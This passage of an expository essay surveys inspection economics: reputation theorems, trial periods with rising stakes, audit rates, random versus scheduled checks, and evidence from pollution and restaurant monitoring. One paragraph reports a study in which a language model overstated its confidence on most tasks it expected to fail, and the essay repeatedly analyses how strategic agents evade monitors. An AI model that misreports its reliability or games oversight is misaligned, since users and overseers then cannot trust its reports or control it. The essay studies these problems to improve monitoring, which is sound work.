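A provider that always chooses high quality is therefore guaranteed a discounted average payoff of at least 2 × δ⁶ per month. This is 1.88 if δ = 0.99, but only 1.06 if δ = 0.9. Without the 1% doubt, the provider could remain in the low-quality outcome, with a payoff of 1. The result supports relying on an agent with a long future to protect, but it does not imply that the agent is honest.

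Fudenberg and Levine extended the result in 1992 to cases where others see the player's actions only through noisy signals. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that the reputation doesn't last in these cases, because in every equilibrium observers eventually learn that a strategic player is strategic.

Their theorem requires that every signal be possible whatever the player does, so that no single signal proves anything, but that the frequency of signals reveal over time how the player is acting. Observers must also have a single best response to the committed behaviour, which must not be part of an equilibrium of the one-period game. In the provider's case, customers buy from a provider they believe to be committed, but a strategic provider would then rather cut quality.

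Suppose 90% of reports on a complying agent are good, compared with 60% of reports on a violating one. Observers think there is a 95% chance that the agent is committed to complying, and they expect a strategic agent to violate half the time. One bad report lowers their estimate only to 88%, which gives a strategic agent little reason to avoid an occasional violation. But if it violates half the time, about 25 of 100 reports will be bad instead of 10, and the estimate will fall from 95% to about 0.2%.

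A strategic agent can't avoid this by always complying. If observers expected that, they would treat a bad report as bad luck, and the agent would lose nothing by violating. So it must violate at least some of the time, and the violations gradually reveal its type.

The two results are compatible because Fudenberg and Levine's concerns the agent's total payoff from the start, while the theorem by Cripps and colleagues concerns what happens eventually. A patient agent can benefit from its reputation for a long time before losing it, and the theorem doesn't establish how long. The theorem is still a reason not to treat an earned reputation as settled. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can have lasting effects if observers have a continuing reason to be uncertain, for example because the agent's type may change, as a firm's could under new owners or managers.

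Accurate inspections are an exception because they break the assumption that no signal is conclusive. In the running example, an inspection never fails an agent that complied, so one failure proves a violation. Cripps and colleagues note that reputations can be permanent when observers see every action perfectly. False alarms make a failed inspection inconclusive again. Even then, a reputation for complying can last if the audit rate is above 25%, because the penalty alone makes complying the agent's best choice in each period. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), a follow-up by the same three economists, studies reputations that the agent itself cannot observe, which is relevant because many inspectors keep their assessments private.

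### When the quality of the checks is unknown

All these models assume that observers know how to interpret the evidence. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) gives the example of environmental labels on products. Some labels have strict standards and others are worthless, so customers who see a label don't know how much they can infer about the firm from it.

Consider an inspector that doesn't know how strict its own tests are. The table shows how often an agent would fail.

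| | Strict tests | Lax tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 10% | 2% |
| Agent violates | 50% | 10% |

If an agent fails 10% of its tests, it could be complying under strict tests or violating under lax ones. More results won't show which, because both explanations predict the same record. An inspector who considered them equally likely at the start will still do so after a thousand tests.

Deb and Ishii show that this can prevent an honest reputation from forming. In their example, good conduct under one kind of monitoring produces the same signals as bad conduct under another. If customers think bad conduct is a likely enough explanation, they never buy, however many signals they see. The firm then has no reason to invest in good conduct, which confirms the customers' pessimism, and being patient doesn't help it.

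Reputation building works again if the firm can take a costly action that reveals how reliable the monitoring is, and if customers think it might be a type that regularly does so. The type that Deb and Ishii construct alternates between phases of revealing the quality of the monitoring and longer phases of ordinary good conduct. It has to keep returning to the revealing phases because, as they show, a burst of such signals at the start is not generally enough. An inspector can measure the reliability of its monitoring more directly, by putting known violations through its own tests and counting how many the tests catch.

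An agent may also be able to influence which tasks count towards its record. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about each task, after which the user either delegates the task or does it herself. The agent earns a fee for each task she delegates, and she sees whether it succeeds only on those tasks. An agent that expects to fail can therefore report low confidence, giving up the fee to keep the failure off its record.

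Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure on a "high confidence" task to bad luck. The agent would then exaggerate its confidence, because doing so would not damage its reputation for honesty.

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this exaggeration loses 68% of what the user and the agent could have gained from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if the user understood exactly how the model was exaggerating, because the user could no longer tell easy tasks from hard ones by its reports. The success rate on delegated tasks is therefore an incomplete record, and an inspector would also need to know which tasks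 the agent turned away.

### Starting small

If strategic agents behave perfectly during a trial, the inspector can try to design one in which they would prefer to misbehave. One method is to start with small stakes and raise them slowly, so that bad agents reveal themselves while they can do little damage. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) analyses this method for two partners who are unsure of each other.

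Hua and Watson's version has a principal, such as a manager, who chooses in each period how much responsibility to give an agent, from 0 to 1. With full responsibility, cooperation brings each of them 1 per period, while a betrayal brings the agent a one-off gain of *x* and ends the relationship. Less responsibility reduces all payoffs in proportion. With δ = 0.9, permanent cooperation at full responsibility is worth 10, so an agent is "good" if *x* is at most 10 and "bad" if it is higher. Good agents may be just as calculating as bad ones, but they have less to gain from betrayal.

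Suppose a bad agent has *x* = 15, and the principal holds responsibility constant during the trial and then raises it to 1. The agent can betray at once for a small gain, or cooperate throughout the trial and betray afterwards for 15. The middle column below shows the lowest level of responsibility at which the agent prefers to betray at once. The last column shows the same threshold for a more patient agent with δ = 0.99 and *x* = 150, which is again one and a half times the value of permanent cooperation.

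| Length of trial | Responsibility needed, δ = 0.9 | Responsibility needed, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 81% | 98% |
| 10 periods | 62% | 97% |
| 20 periods | 29% | 93% |
| 40 periods | 4% | 86% |

A longer trial is useful here, unlike under full inspection, because the agent can take something now, and a long enough delay makes a small gain today more attractive than a large one later. But a delay of 40 periods hardly affects the patient agent. To make it reveal itself, the principal would have to give it 86% of full responsibility, which defeats the purpose of starting small.

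The stakes can also be too low. If responsibility is only 20% in the 20-period trial, the agent with δ = 0.9 passes, then betrays once it has full responsibility. Suppose half of all agents are like this and the principal loses 12 from a betrayal at full responsibility. The principal's expected payoff from promoting an agent that passes is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so it shouldn't promote anyone based on such a trial.

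Even a well-designed trial has a commitment problem. If every bad agent betrays in the first period, all the agents left in the second are good, and the principal would like to give them full responsibility immediately. A bad agent that foresees this will wait until the second period to betray, unless it already has at least 96% of full responsibility in the first. To prevent this, the principal has to keep the stakes low even for agents it no longer has reason to doubt. Watson's 2002 paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that types separate quickly in the most efficient equilibria, but not when partners can renegotiate their plans along the way.

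Bad agents also differ in how slowly responsibility must rise for them to betray at once. With δ = 0.9, the most it can rise per period is 3.7% for an agent with *x* = 15, 5.6% for one with *x* = 20 and 1.9% for one with *x* = 12. If it rises by 3% per period, the agents with *x* = 15 and *x* = 20 betray at the start, while the agent with *x* = 12 waits until the stakes stop rising. The hardest agents to expose are those that are nearly good, because they value the relationship almost enough to keep cooperating for ever.

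In theory, starting with small stakes makes cooperation between good partners possible, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Experiments suggest that people start small without being told to. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let participants divide the stakes between the two stages of a prisoner's dilemma. The stakes should be larger in the second stage, but not so much larger that defectors wait until then to defect. Hua and Watson report that participants did start small in order to cooperate. They also describe an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which participants who knew very little about each other built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

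All of this assumes that the principal notices a betrayal at once. That can be less likely when the stakes are small, for example if a small theft is easier to hide than a large one. Some violations also can't be scaled down. An agent that would leak one very valuable secret has no reason to leak a trivial one first.

### Leaving openings

The inspector can also keep the stakes the same and make detection less certain. Ichino and Muehlheusser (2008) argue in *How often should you open the door* that watching a partner too closely early on can be a mistake if the aim is to find out whether the partner is loyal and the relationship becomes harder to end over time. A partner who has no chance to misbehave reveals nothing about what they would do with one. Looser monitoring tempts a disloyal partner to misbehave while the relationship is still easy to end.

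The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the trial lasts ten periods and half the newcomers are strategic. Assume for now that strategic agents gain nothing from graduating, so they violate whenever the audit rate is below 25%. An agent that fails an inspection must leave.

| Audit rate during the trial | What strategic agents do | Inspections of each honest agent | Chance that an agent who passes is strategic |
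|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Comply | 10 | 50% |
| 30% | Comply | 3 | 50% |
| 24% | Violate | 2.4 | 6% |
| 5% | Violate | 0.5 | 37% |

The inspector learns most by inspecting at a rate just below the one that deters violations. At higher rates, every agent complies and the inspector learns nothing. At much lower rates, strategic agents violate but usually aren't caught. At 24%, the inspector catches nearly all the strategic agents with a quarter of the inspections that full monitoring would take.

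The drawback is that real violations occur during the trial. A strategic agent commits about four on average, and the inspector catches at most one. An inspector may accept that for late paperwork but not for unsafe food. Ichino and Muehlheusser's argument also depends on dismissal becoming more expensive after graduation. Otherwise, the inspector would have less reason to invite violations during the trial.

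In a real scheme, though, a strategic agent that fails during the trial also loses its chance to graduate. If the inspector stops checking graduates, graduating is worth 150, at the time it happens, to an agent with δ = 0.9. The table shows how low the audit rate in a single opening must be to tempt this agent if the inspector checks all the other periods of the trial. The last column is for an agent with δ = 0.99, to which graduating is worth 1,500.

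| Periods until graduation | Audit rate that tempts, δ = 0.9 | Audit rate that tempts, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | below 17.2% | below 0.8% |
| 10 | below 10.8% | below 0.7% |
| 1 | below 5.7% | below 0.7% |

For the first agent, openings work best early in the trial, when promotion is still distant. As promotion nears, the agent behaves well even under light checks, so the last few periods before it are the least informative part of the agent's record.

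The very patient agent passes almost any trial. To tempt it to violate, the inspector would have to audit so seldom that the audits would rarely catch a violation. At an audit rate of 0.6%, the agent would violate in every period and still have a 55% chance of completing 100 periods without failing an audit. If half the newcomers were agents of this kind, more than a third of those who passed would be strategic, and each would have committed 100 violations during the trial.

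The same patience makes this agent easy to deter after graduation, as long as the inspector keeps checking. When δ = 0.99, losing a status worth 5 per period amounts to a total loss of 495, so by the compliance condition a residual audit rate of about 1.9% is enough to keep the agent honest. The agent with δ = 0.9 requires a rate of 11.8%.

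## Surprise checks or scheduled reviews

An audit rate of 11.8% sets how often the inspector checks, but not when. In the running example, the timing has to be random because an inspection catches only violations committed in the same period.

Many real inspections examine something that lasts, such as a firm's accounts or the quality of a school's teaching. The agent's earlier behaviour then affects what the inspector finds, so a review on a known date can motivate good behaviour well before that date.

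Timing is predictable if the agent knows the dates in advance, and random if it knows only the probabilities. Mixed timing combines the two, for example with a guaranteed six months without checks, followed by random checks. The hazard rate is the chance of a check in the next instant, given that none has come so far, expressed as a rate per year. Under an annual review, the hazard rate is zero until the date arrives. If it is constant at 0.9 a year, the chance of a check in the next week is about 1.7%, whether the last check was yesterday or two years ago.

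Predictable inspection dates encourage window dressing, in which the agent makes an effort shortly before an inspection to pass it. Afterwards, the agent slackens because it knows that nobody will look for a while.

### A firm with a reputation to protect

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out the best timing of inspections when the inspector publishes the results and can commit to any timing rule. The firm in their model earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and it pays no fines. The public learns the quality only from inspections.

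Quality is either high or low, and it stays the same until a random shock resets it. With a turnover rate λ of 0.5 a year, a shock comes every two years on average. The more effort the firm is making when a shock comes, the more likely the new quality is to be high, although even full effort can't guarantee it. Effort costs the firm *k* per year, and the firm discounts the future at an interest rate *r*.

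Effort today pays off only if quality is still high when the inspector next comes. Being found high rather than low is then worth 1/(r + λ) to the firm, since the better reputation fades as further shocks become likely. Seen from today, that reward shrinks at the rate r + λ for every year until the inspection, because the firm discounts it and because another shock may undo the effort first. If T is the time until the next inspection and E stands for the average over possible dates, the firm makes full effort when

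λ × E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] / (r + λ) ≥ k

or, rearranged,

E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ k(r + λ)/λ

The left side measures how close the next inspection is. It equals 1 if the inspection is immediate and falls towards 0 as the wait gets longer. The condition has to hold at every moment, not just on average.

With an interest rate of 0.1, a turnover rate of 0.5 and an effort cost of 0.5, the threshold on the right is 0.5 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.6. Under scheduled reviews, the condition is hardest to meet just after a review, when the next one is furthest away. Solving e^(−0.6T) = 0.6 gives T = 0.85, so the inspector has to come every 0.85 years, or 1.17 times a year. If reviews were yearly instead, the firm would make no effort for about the first eight weeks after each one.

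With random checks at a constant hazard rate *m*, the left side is always m/(m + 0.6), which reaches 0.6 when *m* is 0.9. Random checks therefore need only 0.9 inspections a year, about 23% fewer than scheduled reviews. Scheduled reviews need more because they give the firm far more incentive than necessary in the weeks before each date. Random checks at this rate give it exactly enough at every moment.

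The saving depends on how expensive effort is.

| Effort cost | Longest gap between scheduled reviews | Average gap between random checks | Inspections saved by random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 years | 12.2 years | 71% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 years | 3.0 years | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 years | 1.1 years | 23% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 years | 0.32 years | 8% |

If the firm finds effort burdensome, the inspector must visit so often that the timing of each visit hardly matters. Reviews can be years apart when effort is easy, and most of the waste then occurs during the long period when the next review is already close enough to motivate the firm.

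### When the inspector needs the information

So far inspections have served only to motivate the firm. An inspector may also want to know the firm's quality, for example to steer pupils towards better schools or to find a fault in an aircraft before it causes an accident. Random timing is poor for this purpose because it sometimes sends the inspector back a week after the last visit, when quality has almost certainly not changed, and sometimes leaves a firm unexamined for years.

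If the firm needed no motivation, the best policy would be to inspect on a fixed date, when the inspector's uncertainty has grown enough to justify the cost of a visit. Varas and colleagues prove that an inspector who wants both to motivate the firm and to reduce that uncertainty should use mixed timing. After each inspection, the firm gets a check-free interval of known length. When the interval ends, the inspector visits with a set probability. If there is no visit then, random checks follow at the same constant hazard rate as before. The table applies their formula to the worked case.

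| Check-free interval | Chance of an inspection when it ends | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| 3 months | 24% | 0.92 |
| 6 months | 52% | 0.97 |
| 0.85 years | 100% | 1.17 |

Guaranteeing firms three months without a check after each inspection raises the number of inspections by only about 2%, and it spares the inspector visits from which it would learn almost nothing. An inspector with many firms can run the policy with two lists. Recently inspected firms go on the first list, and the inspector doesn't check them for a fixed time. When that time ends, the inspector checks some of them and moves the others to a second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random, regardless of how long they have been on it.

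Purely scheduled reviews are better when information is worth more than incentives. This happens when inspections are cheap enough that the inspector would want them often anyway, which gives the firm enough motivation. It also happens when effort costs the firm little, so the 71% saving in the first table applies only to an inspector that doesn't care what it learns. Random checks are better when inspections or effort are expensive, and when quality changes quickly. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of quick change, since a restaurant can clean up for a scheduled inspection and relax afterwards. For aircraft, where finding the hazard matters most, US rules require some checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

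The check-free interval is safe only because quality persists. A firm that slackens during it is more likely to have low quality later, when the inspector may come. In the running example, a violation leaves no trace, so an agent could violate during such an interval at no risk.

### Too few inspections to go round

Varas and colleagues consider only timing rules that keep the firm at full effort all the time. An inspector with a small budget may be unable to achieve that, and fixed dates can then work better than random ones. If the inspector in the worked case can afford only one inspection every two years, random timing lowers the left side of the condition to 0.5/1.1 = 0.45, below the threshold of 0.6, and the firm never makes an effort. With a fixed date, the firm makes an effort for the last 0.85 years before each review, which is 43% of the time.

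The economist Edward Lazear reached a similar conclusion in 2006 using a one-period model, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to get as much compliance as possible. In the model, monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

In the running example, an agent with no graduated status to lose complies only if the audit rate is above 25%. Suppose the inspector can make only one inspection per ten periods on average. If every period is equally likely to be inspected, the rate is 10% and the agent violates in all ten. If the inspector names three of the ten periods in advance and gives each a one-in-three chance of inspection, the agent complies in those three. With three inspections per ten periods, a random 30% rate deters the agent in every period, and announcing the dates would only let it violate safely in the others. The same reasoning applies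 to what an inspector checks. A teacher who can't test enough to make pupils study the whole syllabus can get them to study more by announcing the topics, but they won't study the rest.

This argument for announcing checks applies only when the inspector has given up on deterring violations at other times or places. It suits an inspector that can identify the periods or places where a violation would do most harm.

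### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

An inspection in the running example shows only what the agent is doing now, and one in Varas and colleagues' model shows a state that the agent can repair. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, study inspections that show whether the agent has ever shirked since its project began. The agent can't hide past shirking by tidying up before a scheduled inspection, so the usual argument against scheduled reviews doesn't apply. An agent that fails an inspection loses the project. If the agent's behaviour doesn't affect how long the project lasts, scheduled and random inspections cost the same.

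Whether periodic or random inspections are better depends on how the project might end. Work can bring a breakthrough, as in a start-up, or prevent a breakdown, as in a nuclear plant. Periodic inspections are best when work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random inspections are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns.

Suppose the interest rate is 0.1 and an uninspected agent would get twice as much from shirking forever as from working. In the first project, work brings a breakthrough at a rate of 10% a year and shirking never does. Scheduled inspections can then be almost seven years apart. By the first inspection, half of the working agents have succeeded, so the inspector doesn't pay to check them, while all the shirkers are still there to be inspected. Random inspections would cost 50% more in total, because some come early and fall on honest agents who were about to finish.

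In the second project, shirking causes a breakdown at a rate of 10% a year, and work prevents it. Scheduled inspections have to come every three and a half years. By then 29% of shirkers have already lost the project to a breakdown, so failing an inspection is no further threat to them. Random inspections cost 17% less because some come sooner, when fewer shirkers have lost the project.

The result depends on shirking leaving permanent evidence. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, two inspections close together are wasteful, and the best policy for preventing breakdowns is a check-free interval followed by random checks, as in the mixed timing above. If the evidence fades once the agent goes back to work, the agent can window-dress again, which favours random checks. An inspector choosing between scheduled and surprise visits should therefore first ask whether the agent could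 put things right after learning the date and before the inspector arrives.

### An inspector that can't commit

The savings from random timing described so far assume that the inspector can commit to it. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies an inspector that can't, and an agent that reports on itself. As in the model with reputation, shocks can put the agent out of compliance despite its best efforts, and only the agent sees when this happens.

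In the best equilibrium for the inspector, inspections take place at fixed intervals as long as the agent reports that it is compliant, and the agent pays no fines. When it reports a breach, it pays a lump sum and then a running fine until it is compliant again, and inspections stop in the meantime. The lump sum grows with the time since the last inspection, because otherwise the agent would hide the breach and hope to recover before the next one. An inspection that revealed a false report would bring the largest possible penalty, but the agent never reports falsely in equilibrium, so the inspector knows the result of each inspection in advance.

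An inspector carries out scheduled reviews because the agent would notice a missed one, conclude that the inspector had stopped being vigilant, and stop complying. The agent can't tell when the inspector skips a random check. An inspector that can't commit in advance to randomising will do so only if every possible date is equally good for it, so it loses nothing by choosing the same date every time.

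An inspector that could commit would do better with random checks, and the difference can be large. In this example, the interest rate is still 0.1, and the turnover rate and effort cost are both still 0.5. If a shock leaves a careful agent compliant 80% of the time and the largest penalty is 15, then by Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, scheduled inspections have to come after every 2.8 years of unbroken compliance, while random ones could come once every ten years on average.

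The gap widens as compliance becomes less persistent. When shocks are very frequent, an agent can recover from almost any breach before a known inspection date, so the cost of scheduled inspections rises without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. Achim and Knoepfle point to German banking supervision as one way to make random inspections credible, because the authorities that order audits are separate from the central bank that carries them out and don't bear the cost.

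Self-reporting also weakens the case for using scheduled reviews to gather information. If the agent truthfully reports every breach, the inspector already knows the state of compliance, and inspections serve only to keep the agent reporting truthfully. This argument depends on penalties large enough to make truthful reporting the agent's better option.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Evidence on predictable timing is hard to get because the inspector normally sees nothing between checks. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, solved this problem with satellites. The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. The agency publishes each year's dates in advance. Counties that break the air-quality standard face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for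 roads.

Zou compared satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth, when the sites took measurements. Weather and business have no six-day cycle, so few explanations are plausible other than people deliberately cutting pollution on monitored days. Further comparisons support this explanation. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar for pollutants without a legal limit. The gap also disappeared around 490 sites when they closed.

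The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the level of the annual standard, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. The timing of the checks therefore distorted the record most after heavily polluted months, when accurate readings were most important. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others, so monitoring had been reducing pollution only on the days when the monitor ran.

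Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They can choose when to issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings issued between 2004 and 2013 and found that they were 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. That difference amounts to only about 100 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap, but it shows that officials responsible for compliance were responding to the monitoring schedule.

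More frequent monitoring reduced the problem. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at those far from any daily monitor. Surprise checks are also of little use if the agent can switch off the monitoring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

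### Restaurants that know the inspector is coming

Restaurant inspections are meant to be a surprise, but an inspector who visits a casino or shopping mall often checks several restaurants in one trip. Once the first inspection begins, the other restaurants can guess that they will be inspected too. Makofske (2019), in *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance*, found that restaurants in Los Angeles County had fewer violations on days when an inspector checked several businesses in the same building. The data didn't show which business was inspected first, so the comparison counted some surprised restaurants as forewarned and probably understated the effect.

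Las Vegas records when each inspection starts. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first in a visit with its results when it was inspected later. Restaurants received 21% more penalty points when they were inspected first, and had 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff can correct quickly. Tests indicated that it wasn't explained by inspectors getting tired or deliberately choosing whom to check first. A warning of perhaps an hour or two was therefore enough for restaurants to hide a good part of what a surprise visit would have found.

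These comparisons show that restaurants tidy up when they can, but not whether they also behave worse the rest of the time because they expect a warning. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, separated the two effects using a change in Maricopa County, Arizona. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by scheduled video call. Most other businesses still got unannounced visits. The study compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that didn't.

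An inspector may see less on a video call, so Makofske began with five types of violation that staff had to test for on camera, using a thermometer or chemical test strips. Video inspections found 53% fewer of these, and nearly all of that drop appeared in the first video inspection. The drop disappeared when surprise visits resumed, so the kitchens had corrected problems before the call rather than learned better habits.

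Video inspections found 39% fewer violations in total than before. The first surprise visit afterwards found 25% more than before the pandemic. The inspector could again see as much of the kitchen as ever, but staff had been preparing for another scheduled call. The increase therefore measures how far standards had slipped between inspections. In establishments that had a second consecutive surprise visit, violations weighted by severity were close to their original level.

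Among higher-risk establishments, those with the worst inspections in 2018 deteriorated by more than 40% when surprise visits stopped, but Makofske found no clear deterioration among those with perfect results that year. In this case, a clean record under surprise inspections predicted good behaviour under predictable ones, which it would not do for strategic agents that comply only because they are constantly watched. However, these kitchens had several years of ordinary business behind them, so the finding may not apply to newcomers trying to earn lighter checks.

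An agent can also learn which inspector is likely to come. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors. They attribute part of the difference to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit, and part to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about and concentrating on it. An inspectorate that randomises its dates but always sends the same person is still partly predictable.

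## Should unpredictable checks continue after graduation?

In Maricopa County, kitchens with perfect records showed no clear decline when surprise inspections stopped. An inspector could take that as a reason to stop checking any agent that has proved itself. The argument against stopping has five premises:

1. A graduate may be strategic.
2. Its record can't rule this out.
3. Violations would still benefit it if the inspector missed them.
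4. Nothing except an inspection is likely to reveal a violation.
5. A graduate that fails an inspection loses only a finite amount.

So an inspector who wants to deter violations must keep the audit rate above zero for as long as the agent has its status. The first four premises alone show that a rate of zero won't deter them. Because the loss is finite, a rate just above zero may not be enough either, since a small chance of that loss may not outweigh the gain. In the running example, the minimum rate is 11.8%. The checks must also be unpredictable, unless violations leave evidence that a scheduled review could find.

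The compliance condition shows how sensitive the minimum is to the agent's situation.

| Change to the running example | Lowest audit rate that deters |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Status is worth 50 per period instead of 5 | 2.0% |
| A violation gains the agent 1 instead of 10 | 1.2% |
| Other signals reveal 5% of violations | 7.1% |
| Other signals reveal 11.8% of violations | 0% |
| Graduation raises the gain from a violation to 100 | No rate is enough |

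In the last row, the gain is more than the 85 the agent could lose, so the inspector shouldn't grant that permission on these terms. The inspector could approve each use in advance, so that a check prevents the violation instead of punishing it. It could also limit what the agent can gain, or make the status more valuable. A status worth 90 per period would bring the required rate back to 11.8%.

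Even if continued checks deter violations, they aren't always worth their cost. Auditing a graduate with 12% probability each period costs an average of 0.24 per period. If one graduate in ten is strategic and would otherwise violate every period, the audits prevent an average of 0.1 violations per graduate per period, which is worthwhile if each violation does more than 2.4 of harm. If only one in a thousand is strategic, the harm has to be more than 240. An inspector of routine paperwork might reasonably stop checking and accept a few violations.

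### Honest graduates and changing agents

A good trial record is sometimes stronger evidence than the argument above implies, because a trial with openings to misbehave, or with stakes that rise slowly, can remove many strategic agents before they graduate. The very patient agents that still pass are the easiest to deter afterwards. If a well-designed trial removed most of the impatient ones, the inspector could reduce the residual inspection rate from 11.8% to about 2%, but would still need some checks.

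Even a trial that identified every strategic agent would only show who was strategic when it ended. An honest agent can become strategic later, for example when a firm changes owners or an employee gets into debt. If each honest agent has a 1% chance of becoming strategic in each period, about 18% will have done so after 20 periods and about 40% after 50. The inspector therefore has less reason to rely on the trial as time passes, but most graduated schemes treat a long time in good standing as a reason to check less.

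Violations might also stop being profitable. In Rossiter and Hester's model, importers that had invested in cleaner production couldn't easily undo the investment when inspections became rarer. If an inspector can confirm such an investment once, there is less need to check every consignment.

### Other ways of finding violations

Customer complaints, accidents and reports from colleagues can also reveal violations. If they reveal a violation with probability *s*, independently of inspections, the inspector needs an audit rate of only (11.8% − *s*)/(1 − *s*). This rate is 2% when *s* = 10%, and the inspector can stop checking once *s* reaches 11.8%.

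For this to work, the signal has to identify the agent, lead to the same loss as a failed inspection, and arrive soon. If a complaint takes ten periods to reach the inspector, the agent counts the loss of 85 as only about 30 when it decides whether to violate. Complaints would then have to reveal at least 34% of violations.

The inspector can't work out *s* from complaints alone, because ten complaints could follow from ten violations or from a thousand. Random checks let the inspector estimate it. If they find 20 violations and complaints had already identified three of them, complaints reveal roughly 15% of violations. An inspector that ends random checks because complaints seem reliable can no longer tell if people stop reporting violations.

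Randomly recalling graduates to close monitoring, as in Friesen's scheme, is another alternative to spot checks. This alone doesn't deter graduates from violating before they are recalled, but it can work if the recall includes a review of everything they have done since the last one.

How well such a review deters violations depends on the penalty. If the agent loses its status and receives a penalty of 40 for each past violation the review finds, a recall rate of just under 3% per period is enough. If the penalty is 40 in total, regardless of the number of violations, the required rate is 11.8% again, because further violations after the first do not increase the penalty. Looking back therefore reduces the number of checks only if the penalty grows with the number of violations. Each review also takes more work than a spot check, and it works only if the agent cannot destroy the evidence.

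### Bonds and deferred pay

An inspector can give the agent more to lose instead of checking more often. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) describe two ways a government could use pay to deter officials from taking bribes. In one, the government monitors officials and pays them enough that they don't want to risk their jobs. It can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. In the other, enforcers become partners of the victims in claiming compensation.

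Deferred pay is especially useful in the last period of a relationship, when the required audit rate would otherwise rise to 25%. If the agent will receive 50 one period after leaving, as long as it never fails an inspection, it has 45 at stake and the required rate returns to 11.8%. An agent that expects to stay for 20 periods values this payment at about 6 when it starts, so the inspector could charge an entrance fee of 6 without making the agent worse off overall.

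Taken to its limit, this reasoning suggests that nobody should spend money on monitoring. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models a worker who deposits a bond with the employer and forfeits it if caught shirking. Shirking gains the worker 1, and ordinary management reveals it with probability *p* even if the employer spends nothing on monitoring, so a bond of 1/*p* is enough to deter it. Monitoring is expensive, whereas the bond costs the employer nothing because honest workers get it back, so the cheapest policy is a large bond and no monitoring.

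The table shows the bond that would deter a graduate in the running example if the inspector made no checks. The bond is in addition to the 85 the graduate already stands to lose.

| Chance that a violation comes to light without inspections | Bond needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 115 |
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,915 |
| 0% | No bond is enough |

The last row shows that a bond cannot replace detection. In the model, the employer can stop monitoring only because shirking is sometimes discovered anyway.

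Real employers monitor their workers a great deal. Dickens and colleagues found that about 7% of US private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Firms looked at every expense claim to some degree, although they could have checked only a few and punished cheats heavily. They also rarely required workers to post explicit bonds.

One possible reason employers rarely require bonds is that workers can't afford them. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because employers could still take whatever a new worker has, or pay nothing at first, and they rarely do. Another possible reason is that an employer holding a large bond has an incentive to accuse honest workers of shirking. Giving forfeited bonds to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, doesn't fully solve this, because the employer could still threaten to report a worker who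 refuses a pay cut. But if fear of such abuse were the main obstacle, large firms with reputations to protect could use bonds more and pay less, yet they pay more.

The law is a more serious limit. English and American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that set damages far above the loss from a breach, but deterrence requires such damages when detection is unlikely. Courts have traditionally treated dismissal as a legitimate business decision, even when the worker loses far more than the shirking cost the employer. This favours schemes that threaten an agent's status over schemes that threaten its savings. Dismissal still has legal costs, since workers with a lot to lose will, as Becker and Stigler point out, spend money fighting it in court.

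Dickens and colleagues suspect that the most important limit is a sense of fairness. Managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offence, so a heavy penalty may never be imposed. Asking for a bond can also suggest distrust and offend workers who would never have shirked.

A single large penalty has a further drawback, which George Stigler described in 1970. If a thief faces execution for taking $10, he might as well take $10,000. Likewise, a graduate that will lose everything for any violation has no reason to prefer a small one. The inspector can avoid this by taking a larger share of the bond for more serious violations.

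Bonds and deferred pay are therefore a good way to reduce the rate of audits needed after graduation. They can replace audits completely only when something else reveals violations and someone is willing to impose the penalty.

### Monitoring that thins out with tenure

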